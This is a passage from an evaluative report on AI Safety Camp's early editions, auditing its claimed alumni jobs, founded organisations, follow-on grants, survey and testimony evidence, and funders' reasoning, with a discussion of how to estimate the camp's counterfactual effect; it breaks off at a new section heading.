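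A record compiled this way will mostly include people who stayed in touch, comment on the field's forums or work somewhere well known. An alumna who took a government ministry job and never wrote back would probably be missing.

### Recounting the 43 jobs

The later list covers 30 organisations. Some entries are ordinary jobs, such as two at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Others are internships, places on a scholars program or a single contract, and the founders have their own entries. The table compares the later list with the corrected list in AI Safety Camp's December 2023 appeal.

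| Kind of entry | December 2023 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22 | 29 |
| Scholars | 4 | 4 |
| Interns | 7 | 7 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Total without founders | 34 | 41 |
| Founders | At least 13 | At least 16 |
| Total | At least 47 | At least 57 |

No combination of the five kinds of entry in the later list adds up to 43. Only 29 entries contain the word "job", and adding the scholars, interns and contract brings the total to 41. Jobs and founders together come to at least 45.

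The most likely explanation for the gap of two is that someone counted from a slightly different version of the list or knew of two positions missing from it. The gap would hardly matter if the rest of the total consisted of jobs. But the organisers must have counted either internships or founders to get anywhere near 43, and a donor reading "43 jobs" would probably not expect that figure to include seven summer interns.

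It is less clear whether to count the four research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as having jobs. FHI paid its research scholars a salary for up to two years, so it would be reasonable to include them, which brings the total to 33. A stricter count would exclude them, leaving 29.

The 29 jobs are spread over 20 employers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, accounts for four. Conjecture, an AI safety company, accounts for three, and no other employer has more than two. It is mildly reassuring that the total doesn't depend on one friendly organisation hiring everyone. However, six of the jobs are at organisations that the list also credits alumni with founding (four at Apollo, one at Leap Labs and one at AI Standards Lab), so the camp gets credit for the founding and again for each alumnus hired.

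The organisers wrote on Manifund that learning by doing at the camp "has led to" the 43 jobs. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that alumni "went on to take" them. The second wording is better, since a list of positions can't show why alumni took them.

In its appeal for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp dropped both numbers but still claimed a record of helping people get jobs and start organisations.

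### The ten organisations

The later list supports the count of organisations, giving at least one founder for each of ten: Apollo Research, Arb Research, AI Safety Support, AI Standards Lab, BlueDot, Leap Labs, Stop AI, and three that appear only as the initials ACS, AISAF and ERO. The count was eight in December 2023, before Stop AI and AISAF were added.

The organisers described three of these organisations, Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab, as "launched out of camp conversations". They introduced the three names with "include", so the list may be incomplete. For the other seven, the page claims only that a founder had once attended the camp.

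The ten organisations also differ a lot in size and purpose. Arb Research is a consultancy, Stop AI is a protest group, and BlueDot runs courses. Four of the ten have a single alumnus listed as founder, and an organisation counts in full even if that person started it with several others who had no connection to the camp.

### What share of participants

How good a result 43 jobs is depends on the number of participants. The December 2023 appeal gave a total of 251 over eight editions. According to AI Safety Camp, the ninth edition had 159 more, which makes 410. The share with a recorded position depends on which total one uses and on what one counts.

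| What one counts | Number | Share of 251 | Share of 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries marked "job" | 29 | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| All entries except founders | 41 | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| The organisers' headline | 43 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| All entries | 57 | 22.7% | 13.9% |

The same list can therefore give a share anywhere from 7% to 23%. For the later list, 410 is the better denominator, because the organisers published that list after the ninth edition had ended. But that edition finished in the spring of 2024, so its 159 participants had well under a year to find a job. Including them may make the camp look worse than it turns out to be, but the share is too high if they are left out and any of them are on the list.

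The earlier list avoids part of this problem because both it and the total of 251 date from December 2023. The share is 8.8% for jobs and 18.7% for all entries. The eighth edition had taken place earlier that year, so some participants were still recent.

These percentages also divide positions by camp places rather than counting people. The share is too high if one person holds two positions on the list, and too low if someone attended twice and so filled two places. Nobody outside the camp can correct for either without names.

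None of this gives a rate for 2018 to 2021. The first five editions account for 121 of the 410 places, but the list doesn't show how many of the positions went to those participants. Applying the overall rate to them would mean assuming that every edition did equally well. A reader of Arb Research's assessment objected to this kind of pooling because the format, leadership and participants had changed so much between camps. Early alumni have also had longer to find work, so more of them would probably have a position by now even if their camps were no better.

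### Early alumni who can be identified

Other sources do show where a few people from the early editions went, and it is usually possible to guess which entry is theirs.

| Person | First camp | Later position | Probable entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Linsefors | AISC1 | Intern at MIRI, then founder of AI Safety Support | MIRI intern, AI Safety Support founder |
| Gavin Leech | AISC1 | PhD student in AI at Bristol, co-founder of Arb Research | Arb Research founder |
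| Misha Yagudin | AISC2 | Director of Arb Research | Arb Research founder |
| JJ Hepburn | AISC3 | Worked with Linsefors at AI Safety Support | AI Safety Support founder |

If these guesses are right, four people account for five entries, two of which are Linsefors's. She qualifies as an alumna because she was a member of a research team in Las Palmas, but she is an odd case to count because she also started the camp. A reader who sees "MIRI (1 intern)" will probably picture a newcomer whom the camp helped rather than its originator.

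Hepburn's path is closer to what the organisers hoped for. He took part in the third camp, helped to organise the fourth and then joined AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. Much of what early alumni did next also supported other people's careers, though the organisers had talked about producing researchers in their first plan.

Early alumni probably lead or co-founded two more of the ten organisations. Jan Kulveit, from the Prague camp, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which is presumably the "ACS" on the list. Jamie Bernardi, from the 2021 team whose agent queried a mentor for help, co-founded BlueDot. With Arb Research and AI Safety Support, that would make four of the ten.

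Apollo might be a fifth, depending on who counts as an alumnus. Ellen counted two of its co-founders as alumni. One is presumably Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in 2022. The other may be Lee Sharkey, whose name appears in brackets after the 2021 goal misgeneralization team in the organisers' list of outputs. If the count of positions includes outside collaborators like Sharkey, the count of participants should too, but the camp's 2021 statistics leave them out.

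The list is badly suited to recording a path like that of Chris Leong, who took part in 2020. He returned several years later to lead a camp project on AI systems that give wise advice, then won a place on a fellowship in technical AI governance. The list does not include the fellowship, but the fellowship came after the list was published.

### Positions that are missing

The clearest evidence that the record was incomplete comes from Apollo Research. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked there, commented on the December 2023 appeal that he and three of his colleagues were alumni. Ellen replied that he had missed two of the four. Bushnaq then changed the number of colleagues from three to five. Ellen checked again and wrote that Apollo employed five alumni, then corrected this to six. The corrected list has two co-founders and four other employees there.

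The organisers at first knew of only two of the six alumni at Apollo, one of the better-known organisations in the field. They found the other four because one employee happened to read a fundraising post. There is no reason to think that Apollo was the only employer with missing alumni, but the share missing there, two thirds, can't be applied to all positions, because Apollo came up only because its entry was wrong.

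The list also leaves out PhD students and independent researchers, although the organisers noted that many more alumni were working on AI safety in these roles. Independent research on a short grant was a common way to work in the field. One alumnus, commenting on Arb Research's assessment, said he had gone from the camp to a mentoring program and then to about a year of independent research, with funding for another eight and a half months. The list would have no entry for that work because he had no employer.

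Some omissions from the list are due only to timing. Marcel Mir, a lawyer from the ninth edition, wrote under the later appeal that he was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, but the list has no entry for the job.

### Entries that are doubtful

Other errors are in the opposite direction. Twelve of the 41 non-founder entries are internships, scholarships or a contract, which are all temporary. An internship can lead someone to pursue a career in the field or to do something else, and the list doesn't show which happened.

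Even the ordinary jobs on the list may have ended. Every entry from December 2023 was still there a year later, including seven at FHI, which Oxford University closed in April 2024. The list therefore shows positions that alumni have held at some point, so it can only grow and doesn't measure how many alumni work in the field at any one time.

The list also covers only what participants did after the camp, so readers can't tell whether someone moved into AI safety or was already working in it. For example, one of the two FHI interns may be Tom McGrath, who already had his internship before the first camp and so didn't get it because of the camp.

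The organisers added a note to the December 2023 appeal saying that they now considered positions at OpenAI "net negative" and were seriously concerned about positions at the other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Those positions remained on the list. Ellen later told a potential donor that alumni working at OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us".

Removing the one OpenAI job would leave 28 jobs. Removing all entries for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, on the view that all three are racing to build dangerous systems, would leave 27 jobs and 36 of the 41 entries overall. Someone with different opinions would remove different entries. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition, was uneasy about the campaign to stop or pause AI development, and the later list includes two jobs at Pause AI and a founder of Stop AI. Calling all these positions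 successes requires a view about which work makes AI safer, and people in the field disagree about that.

### A check from outside

Arb Research addressed part of the problem more soundly by picking 101 participants from AISC4 to AISC6 and looking up their work before and after the camp, whether or not they had answered its survey. The sample could therefore include people who had dropped out of touch, and those who had published on AI safety before the camp would not be mistaken for newcomers.

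Sixty-seven of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. Twenty-one had their first relevant publication after the camp, not counting their camp project and any work that followed from it. These shares are much higher than the organisers' list suggests, mainly because writing a post is easier than getting a job. The publications could also be about AI in general, so the 48 could include participants who went on to ordinary careers in machine learning.

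Arb's sample covers the fourth and fifth camps and the 2022 edition, but not the three in-person camps. The fourth and fifth camps had 46 participants between them, a little under half of Arb's total. The camp's statistics list about 91 participants across the three editions, fewer than Arb counted, so Arb probably included some outside collaborators or people who had dropped out. Arb didn't report results separately for each edition.

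The survey results were much more favourable. Of the 24 people who replied, 17 (71%) were working in AI safety or had side projects in it, one had left the field, and one was still hoping to get in. But Arb estimated that there were 249 past participants, and if none of those who didn't reply had stayed involved, the true share would be 7%. If people still in the field were more likely to reply, the true share is somewhere between 7% and 71%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

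Arb quoted the December 2023 version of the organisers' own list in full without auditing it, and introduced it by saying that organisations had hired participants for "dozens of positions". One reader was impressed by how many alumni had found relevant jobs. Sam Holton, who did the investigation, then used the list in the comments to roughly estimate how many alumni become research scientists. Readers could easily have mistaken the organisers' count for one of Arb's findings.

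Arb is also on the list. Its directors, Leech and Yagudin, are both alumni, and a note on the assessment declared this as a conflict of interest. According to the note, Holton worked independently, though the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. The tracking of 101 people is probably the part least vulnerable to this conflict, because someone else could check it against the same publications.

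### Follow-on grants

A follow-on grant pays for a team to continue a project it began at the camp. The later appeal lists these grants by edition, so for this outcome the early camps can be separated from the rest.

| Edition | Funded projects | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 1 | 1 | $30,000 |
| AISC2 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| AISC3 | 1 | 4 | $240,000 |
| AISC4 | 1 | 1 | $5,000 |
| AISC5 | 2 | 3 | $49,000 |
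| AISC1 to AISC5 | 5 | 9 | $324,000 |
| AISC6 | 2 | 2 | $135,000 |
| AISC7 | 1 | 2 | $305,000 |
| AISC8 | 1 | 4 | $594,000 |
| AISC9 | 2 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | $1,378,000 |

The total rounds to the $1.4 million in the headline, but the first five editions account for less than a quarter of it. In the December 2023 appeal, the total was $613,000, and the early editions accounted for almost half. Of the $765,000 added after that, only $26,000 was for an early project, the 2021 team working on agents with several objectives. Most of the increase went to one policy project from the 2023 camp.

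That policy project seems to have become AI Standards Lab. If so, it appears as $594,000 in grants, one of the ten organisations, at least two founders and a job. Each entry may be correct, but a donor who adds them together will count one success four times. The $305,000 under AISC7 is for work that Ellen himself leads on whether artificial general intelligence can be controlled at all. That grant money is more than a fifth of the total, and it is weak evidence of how the camp helps newcomers.

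#### One team with most of the early money

Modeling Cooperation received $240,000 of the $324,000 that went to teams from the early editions, and the other four funded teams shared the remaining $84,000. Jonas Müller, Miles Tidmarsh and Vasily Kuznetsov formed Modeling Cooperation at the 2019 camp. They built a mathematical model of how competing AI developers might come to cooperate, and software to run it.

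The team's funding came from four grants, three of them from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Repeat grants are better evidence than one large grant would have been, because the funder had a chance to see what the first grant produced before giving more. But the camp deserves less of the credit for each successive grant. By the fourth, SFF was presumably judging the team on its recent work rather than on the ten-day camp in Spain.

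Two of the SFF grants are listed at exactly $83,000. SFF may have given the same amount twice, or someone may have entered one grant in the table twice. Both versions of the appeal list the pair, so the later version doesn't resolve this. If one is a duplicate, the early total falls to $241,000 and the overall total to about $1.3 million.

The remaining early grants were small. The 2021 team on pessimistic agents received $3,000, and the 2020 survey of AI researchers received $5,000. At Paul Christiano's rate of $10,000 a month, together they would have paid one person for less than a month. At the same rate, the multi-objective team's $46,000 would have covered about four and a half months, and the bounded-rationality team's $30,000 would have covered three.

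Five of 36 early teams received a recorded grant. None of those teams came from Prague, the camp with the most listed outputs. The bounded-rationality team has a grant but no listed output. Because the teams with grants and the teams with outputs only partly overlap, it is useful to look at both measures.

The edition labels may not be exact. The organisers listed the survey under AISC4, but a commenter named Sam, evidently Sam Clarke, recalled meeting his collaborators and doing the project at AISC3. He was writing several years later and may have misremembered the number. Moving the survey would shift $5,000 from AISC4 to AISC3 and leave the total unchanged.

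#### How complete the grants table is

Arb Research reported that follow-on projects had raised roughly $600,000 and that the median project's first grant was $20,000. Both figures can be calculated from the organisers' December 2023 table, which is almost certainly where Arb got them, so they don't independently confirm the table.

Bushnaq got his team's missing $125,000 grant added to that table and mentioned at the time that further grants related to the project had followed. The later appeal still lists only the $125,000, so the total for later editions is probably too low.

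The early total may also be too low because the table covers only money for projects that began at a camp, and funders in this field often pay individuals. If an alumnus of the Madrid camp had dropped his team's project and won a grant for his own idea, that grant would count as neither a job nor a follow-on grant.

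## Interviews and testimony on what the camp changed

The simplest way to find out whether the camp influenced alumni to go into AI safety is to ask them, since a list of their jobs can show only that they entered the field. Participants know what they were planning before they applied, although even they have to guess what they would have done without the camp.

### Steiner's interviews

Early in 2022, Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a PhD in physics, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. He published his conclusions in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He interviewed nobody from the sixth edition, which was running at the time, so his interviews cover the first five.

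Steiner didn't say how many people he interviewed or which camps they had attended. He also didn't speak to the organisers, because Ellen misread his request as one sent to many programs. Ellen was later glad, because it meant the organisers' ideas about the camp could not have influenced what Steiner wrote.

Steiner revised his rough idea of what the camp was mainly about after the interviews. *Testing fit* means trying research to learn whether it suits you, *signalling* means producing work that shows your ability to employers or funders, and *object-level research* means useful work on the research problem itself.

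| What the camp is about | Steiner's guess before | Steiner's guess after |
|---|---|---|
| Testing fit | No separate figure | 35% |
| Signalling | 35% | 30% |
| Object-level research | 25% | 15% |
| Learning | 15% | No separate figure |
| Everything else | 25% | 20% |

Participants had chosen projects that excited them, but everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they had been less ambitious than they could have been. They wanted to make something they were proud of. They often valued what they had learned about themselves rather than what they had learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. More often, participants left more confident that they could contribute.

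He said learning became less important because the participants knew more than he had expected. Many had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment, mostly through independent study and local groups. They reminded him of early graduate students, who have skills but little research experience.

Steiner was unsure about his largest category. He wondered whether some participants were really "testing the waters to make it easier to jump in". If they had already decided on the career, the camp deserves less credit than if it had changed an undecided person's plans, because it only made it easier to start something they would probably have begun anyway.

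The percentages are one person's impressions, and they describe only the relative shares of the benefits, so they could fit a camp that changed ten careers or one that changed two. They are still informative about priorities. The founders' 2018 plan put research output first, whereas Steiner gave it about a seventh of the weight.

#### Mentors and remote work

Mentors mattered less than Steiner had expected. Most put in few hours, so the teams made the decisions, and a mentor served as an "occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. This fits the mediocre scores participants gave mentoring and feedback in 2020 and 2021. Most of these participants had received very little mentoring, so this evidence doesn't show that mentoring is useless.

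Interviewees also tended to think they would prefer a remote camp, although they had not tried both kinds. Steiner's sample leaned towards 2020 and 2021, so they had probably only attended online and were choosing the format they knew. Some participants in Prague had felt strongly that being in one place helped. Steiner thought lower costs and easier logistics still made a strong case for remote projects, but he said this might apply mainly to machine learning.

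#### The organisers' replies

Ellen replied that Steiner's weights matched his own impressions of AISC1 to AISC5. His agreement is some support for the weights, since he had been involved in all five camps. But he had read Steiner's numbers before giving his opinion, and people asked to comment on a figure tend to give answers close to it.

Ellen also said that connections with other participants, organisers and speakers had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers. He left networking out of the weights because it overlaps with the other categories and he didn't know how to weight it separately. For example, a participant might hear about a grant from a teammate and then start an organisation.

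Ellen disagreed slightly about the role of research. He accepted that the results had been a smaller part of the camp's value, but he and other past organisers believed that the rest depended on serious research. A participant who only pretends to do research for ten days won't find out whether they like it. For future in-person camps, he guessed weights of 35% for research and 15% for testing fit, the reverse of Steiner's figures.

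Linsefors came across the post later and wrote that it fitted her own view of the camp very well.

### Filan's survey of alignment resources

In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk interview podcast AXRP, surveyed people on how useful they found various resources for learning about AI alignment. The camp's organisers cited the survey in their December 2023 appeal because the camp had ranked first for "average usefulness".

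Filan wanted to know how useful his podcast was, so he tried not to make it obvious that he ran the survey. The public invitation, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), was anonymous and referred to him as "an external collaborator" of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Respondents saw a list of 24 resources, including books, podcasts, courses and talks, and ticked those they had spent more than 30 minutes on. They then rated each of these from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Filan received ratings from 99 people.

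The camp averaged 3.4, ahead of conversations with alignment researchers at conferences (3.1) and an online course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (3.0). Filan didn't report how many of the 99 people rated the camp, but his other figures imply that at most 25 did. He also ranked the resources by total usefulness, the average rating multiplied by the number of ratings. Every resource outside the top six, including the camp, had a total of 85 or less, and 85 divided by the camp's average of 3.4 is 25.

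The same calculation works for the groups within the survey.

| Group | Camp's average usefulness | Standard error | Position | People who rated the camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 3.4 | 0.2 | First | At most 25 |
| Trying to move into an alignment career | 3.5 | 0.3 | Tied for first | At most 4 |
| Spending time on technical alignment problems | 3.2 | 0.3 | Level with conversations at the top | At most 9 |
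| Paid to do technical alignment research | 3.7 | 0.3 | First | 3 |

The paid researchers' total was no more than 19, which allows at most five ratings. With five or fewer whole-number ratings, the average can be 3.7 only if three people answered, two giving a 4 and one a 3. The limit of four for people trying to enter the field comes from another question, about recommending the camp. Their answers averaged 3.0 with a standard error of 0.9, which is larger than five people's answers could produce.

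The camp's first place among professionals depends on three people's ratings. Some of the others who rated it may have attended the sixth edition, which ended just as the survey began, and the results don't separate them from early participants.

Ratings of a camp and a podcast are also hard to compare. Anyone who had listened to half an hour of a podcast could rate it, including people who then lost interest, whereas camp participants had applied, passed an interview and given up many evenings or a holiday. People who do that usually expect to like the camp, and most of those who would have disliked it never apply. Filan warned that when a few people use a resource and all find it very useful, it is hard to tell whether anyone else would.

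Respondents were less enthusiastic about recommending the camp. Filan measured this on another scale from 0 to 4, where 3 meant a 60–80% chance of recommending something. The paid researchers averaged 3.0 for recommending the camp to newcomers, which put it fifth, behind options including the online course (3.7) and Robert Miles's videos (3.4). This may be because they knew the camp doesn't suit everyone.

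The organisers described the result accurately, but it is weak evidence of what the camp changed, because a participant who found the camp extremely useful might still have entered the field without it.

### What alumni have said

Several alumni have publicly described what the camp did for them, mostly in the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's January 2024 appeal. The most emphatic statement comes from someone who attended after 2021, outside the period this report covers.

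| Person | Edition | What they said, or what others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Leech | AISC1, 2018 | The camp was pivotal in his move into AI safety |
| Brandon Perry (probably) | AISC2, 2018 | It helped him find out that policy research was not for him |
| Peter Barnett | 2021 | It was "somewhat useful" for getting started |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 2021–22 | It influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety |
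| Lucius Bushnaq | 2022 | Without it, there was a good chance he would never have become a researcher in the field |
| Unnamed participant | Apparently 2023 | They regretted joining |

Bushnaq had a physics PhD when he took part and later worked on interpretability at Apollo Research. He thought no other program could have replaced the camp for him, and that the project he began there was basically still going at Apollo two years later. His account is detailed and credible, and he had backed it with a €5,000 donation. But his experience is better evidence for the 2022 format, in which mentors proposed the projects, than for the earlier one.

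Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, said he had learned a lot, but he thought the camp had done less for him than MATS, a full-time program in which newcomers work with an established researcher. He recommended the camp especially for people with little experience who wanted to test their fit.

Barnett's "somewhat useful" is the most direct public comment from the online camps of 2020 and 2021. He added that, in hindsight, his understanding of the problems had been pretty poor.

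A user called "branperr", almost certainly Brandon Perry, who co-wrote the Prague team's paper on policymaking, wrote the comment about policy research. He added that the camp had also been very valuable for his research partner, who became a professional researcher. If so, the project helped one of its two members enter research and steered the other away from it. Both are useful results of testing fit, but a count of research careers would include only the first.

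#### The survey by Arb Research

Arb Research asked alumni about the camp's influence more systematically. Holton and Yagudin (2024) reported in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that 4 of the 24 respondents believed the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment work, and another 8 described it as a nudge in a direction they were already heading.

Elsewhere, the assessment gives the number who called the camp pivotal as five. The difference is only one person, but there were so few answers that it changes the share from 17% to 21%. One of those answers came from Leech, whom the assessment presents as typical of the group. He presumably answered honestly, but his own firm was collecting the evidence.

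The survey also has some evidence on signalling. Of the 20 people who answered the question, 14 had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and two of these believed it had been crucial to getting a grant or a safety-related job. Most of them apparently thought the work was worth showing to an employer, but Arb did not ask any employers whether it affected their decisions.

Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and real changes of direction to be hard to find. He was surprised by how many said they owed their position to the camp. His change of mind is slightly stronger evidence than an organiser's would be, because he had no previous connection with the camp.

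#### One participant who regretted joining

The negative case is known only from Linsefors, who reported that one participant in the previous edition said they regretted joining because they could have learned more by spending the time on other things. She took this seriously, but she regularly met alumni who told her how useful the camp had been, which convinced her that it was "clearly very net positive".

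Linsefors heard many compliments and one regret, but she was more likely to hear compliments than regrets. The alumni she met had mostly stayed in AI safety or kept in touch with others who had. Someone who spent four months on a dull project and went back to web development had little reason to contact her, and few people enjoy telling a volunteer organiser that her program was a waste of time.

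The participant who regretted joining asked what else they could have done with the time. That comparison matters more than whether the camp was useful, because almost any hundred hours spent on research with interesting people would be useful.

A few detailed accounts from people who say they would otherwise have done something else are good evidence that the camp sometimes changes a career. They can't show how often this happens, because the people who speak up are not a random sample. Linsefors asked Arb Research to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. These interviews could show how much credit the camp deserves for its best-known successes, but they would leave out everyone else.

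### Counting the extra researchers

Some participants would have become researchers anyway. Suppose *N* people take part, a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them enter the field, and a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of the same people would have entered it without the camp. The number of extra researchers is then

*N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

With 100 participants and a *p*<sub>1</sub> of 10%, ten people become researchers. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is 5%, five of them would have done so without the camp, so the camp has produced five extra researchers. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is 8%, it has produced two. An organiser who tracked all 100 people perfectly would see the same ten careers in both cases.

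Finding every missing job on the organisers' list would therefore give an accurate *p*<sub>1</sub> but no information about *p*<sub>0</sub>.

One reason to expect a high *p*<sub>0</sub> for the early camps is that participants had usually been interested in AI safety for a year or more. Steiner pointed out that this made it hard to separate the camp's effect from the direction they were already taking. But there were few other ways into the field in 2018, so some people who were keen to enter it might have given up without the camp. Nobody has measured which of these factors mattered more.

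Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate the camp's effect from participants' histories. They began with the 21 of 101 tracked participants whose first relevant publication came after the camp. They then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight people, or 7.9% of those tracked, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

This method sensibly removes the most obvious cases of people who would have entered AI safety anyway, but it relies on a guess about each person. A participant without research experience might have entered a year later by another route, which would make the figure too high. Removing a machine-learning researcher would make the figure too low if that person would have stayed in ordinary AI work without the camp. There was no comparison group to show which error was larger.

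The formula doesn't capture some of what participants valued. If, without the camp, Perry would have tried policy research for two years and then quit, the camp saved him two years but added no researchers. If he would have stayed in a job that didn't suit him, the formula counts his better choice as a loss. It also leaves out people who never wanted a research job, such as a 61-year-old novelist who joined the 2022 edition to learn about alignment and make contacts so that he could write about it.

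The result also depends on when one counts researchers. If the camp only helps someone enter the field two years earlier, it adds a researcher to counts made during those two years but not to later ones.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Estimating *p*<sub>0</sub> requires people who resemble the participants but did not attend. Rejected applicants are the obvious choice because they wanted to attend and were free at the right time, but comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would introduce a selection effect and probably overstate the camp's benefit.

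The solution is to compare only applicants close to the admission line. If a program scores 400 applicants and admits the top 200, the person ranked 195th is probably very similar to the person ranked 205th, and a slightly different interview could have reversed their positions. If 10% of those just above the line later enter the field and 5% of those just below it do, then *p*<sub>0</sub> for borderline applicants is about 5%, and the program accounts for roughly the other five percentage points. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity* because it measures the jump in outcomes at the line.

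It takes four steps:

1. Give every applicant a score before deciding whom to admit.
2. Admit people strictly by score, or record every exception.
3. Some years later, look up both groups in the same way, for example through publications and job histories, without relying on who answers emails.
4. Compare the people within a narrow band on either side of the line, allowing for any general tendency of higher scorers to do better.

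The comparison is still valid even though some rejected applicants will join another program, because *p*<sub>0</sub> should include whatever people do when they can't attend the camp. The method fails if rejection discourages people from the field, because the rejected group would then do worse than if the camp had not existed. It also applies only to borderline applicants. The best applicants might have succeeded anyway, or they might have gained the most.

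The early camps would have been difficult to study in this way. The interviews with applicants were mostly conversations, and nothing suggests that the organisers ranked people on a single scale. At the first camp, a place also depended on finding a team, so there was no clear cutoff for admission. There were also few rejected applicants to compare with participants. According to the camp's own statistics, the organisers turned away only about four applicants for Las Palmas in 2018, four in 2020, and about 73 over all five editions.

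The 38 people who were accepted but never joined are also an imperfect comparison group, even though the organisers had judged them good enough, because their reasons for dropping out can affect whether they enter the field. Someone who lost interest in AI safety is less likely to enter it than a participant, while someone who dropped out because a research institute hired them is more likely to.

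Even with perfect scores, a single camp of about 20 people would be too small to reliably show an effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line. If the camp doubled participants' chances of entering the field from 5% to 10%, and each group had ten people, an average of one participant and 0.5 rejected applicants would become researchers. In slightly more than half of such comparisons, the participants would do no better than the rejected applicants.

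The five early editions had 121 places in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 435 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% would take about 3,200 in each group. These are minimums for a simple comparison of two groups, and a study limited to people near the admission line would need more.

A much larger effect, such as a rise in the chance from 5% to 25%, could be detected with only about 50 people in each group, which several editions combined could provide. The organisers could also pool their applicants with those of similar programs that follow people up in the same way. The 2022 edition alone turned away more than twice as many people as the first five camps combined.

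## Funders' judgements and the cost of each new researcher

Grantmakers had no comparison group either, but they had money at stake and could question past participants privately. The Long-Term Future Fund, which in 2021 described itself as the camp's "most central and reliable funder", published its reasons for each grant, along with its doubts.

### One fund manager's changing opinion

The Fund made four grants to the camp between 2019 and 2021, worth $180,000 in all.

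| Grant report | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $25,000 | The third camp, in Madrid |
| August 2019 | $41,000 | A camp about to be renamed the AI Safety Research Program |
| November 2019 | $29,000 | The Toronto camp, which moved online |
| May 2021 | $85,000 | "A virtual and physical camp" |

Oliver Habryka, one of the Fund's managers, wrote up all four grants. Other managers took part in the decisions, but the published reasons give only his opinion, which changed over time, so they are not four independent endorsements.

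Only $54,000 of the money clearly went to the five early editions. The August 2019 applicants called their event the fourth camp, and the Fund then counted Toronto as the fifth. AI Safety Camp's statistics list Toronto as the fourth, so the $41,000 seems to have paid for a separate event missing from those statistics. The $85,000 has a payout date of 2 April 2021, when the fifth edition was already under way and using leftover money. It probably paid for later camps, although Habryka based his decision on what he had learned about the early ones.

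#### Three grants in 2019

By the spring of 2019, Habryka had talked to several past participants and heard good things. He liked the technical approach the camp encouraged and saw few other openings for newcomers in Europe. He also saw this lack of alternatives as a risk, because the camp might become the main meeting place for alignment researchers in Europe, and a poor camp could then cause lasting problems. He wasn't sure he had seen any significant good outcomes, but the cost was small and he was fairly confident the grant was a good bet.

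His main worry was conflict. The reviews he had read suggested to him that it had "negatively affected many participants". The published feedback from 2018 supports only a milder claim, because people in Las Palmas got along well and a minority in Prague complained about their teammates. Nicole Ross, who had considered funding the camp through another program, EA Grants, had related concerns, which the Long-Term Future Fund published alongside Habryka's. She thought a very talented participant might work with weaker teammates and leave with a low opinion of the whole field. She also pointed out that any residential event carries a risk of harassment or other harm, which organisers find hard to handle well.

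Habryka had wanted to talk to the organisers before renewing the grant, but they applied again sooner than he expected, and he approved the $41,000 without talking to them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, he called it the grant he was "most uncertain about" of those he had recommended. He expected most research from events like this to be poor, and he hadn't looked closely enough at the camp to change his mind.

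By then his biggest concern was mentoring. He thought much of the value of a research retreat came from contact with experienced researchers, and that a lack of it could explain some of the problems he saw in the camp's output. He gave the Prague participants credit for all having produced a write-up or some code, which was a little too generous, because two of the ten teams have nothing in the organisers' list. He also saw no sign that alignment researchers had commented on any of the work, but five established researchers had commented on the project on false rewards at some stage.

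After approving the grant, Habryka learned that some of the feedback he had received was about the Prague summer school. He said this left him with even less information than he had thought. He didn't say whether the mix-up also affected what he had heard that spring.

Some of the plans in the organisers' application were reassuring. The organisers would begin with a three- or four-day workshop to choose topics and form teams, and Habryka learned that experienced researchers would attend. They also planned a larger survey of past participants for later in 2019. That survey apparently never happened, since Linsefors wrote in January 2024 that the camp had lacked the staff for a proper follow-up study.

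Habryka wrote in August that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly. Less than three months later, the Fund paid $29,000 for the Toronto camp. According to EA Funds, he had since contacted more past participants, and their answers were "overall, quite positive". He had also come to think that events of this type mattered more than he had assumed.

#### The survey before the 2021 grant

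He did a fuller check before the $85,000 grant. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that he sent a survey to some past participants and spoke to alumni who had since done promising work. Some told him they had benefited greatly, and none had noticed any substantial harm. As far as he could tell, everyone he contacted thought the camp was at worst slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done with their time.

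Habryka was still concerned about mentoring, which he thought had hardly improved. He funded the camp anyway because newcomers wanted more events like it than anyone was offering. With so much demand, the camp was not crowding out a better program, and he saw no reason to expect one to appear if the camp closed.

His survey is useful because he asked people to compare the camp with their alternatives, which the organisers mostly did not do in their feedback forms. He also had no reason to flatter the program. But he did not publish how many people replied or how he chose whom to ask, and alumni who have done promising work are the most likely to speak well of the camp. Those who replied presumably knew that a funder was asking, and anyone grateful to the organisers would have wanted to help them. The answers are good evidence that the camp rarely wasted people's time, but much weaker evidence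 about how many careers it changed.

The grants are also weaker endorsements than they look. Habryka said in 2019 that he often funded a project because it was one of the only ones of its kind and passed "a moderate bar for quality". A program could meet that standard without being good at what it did.

### What the Fund thought of individual alumni
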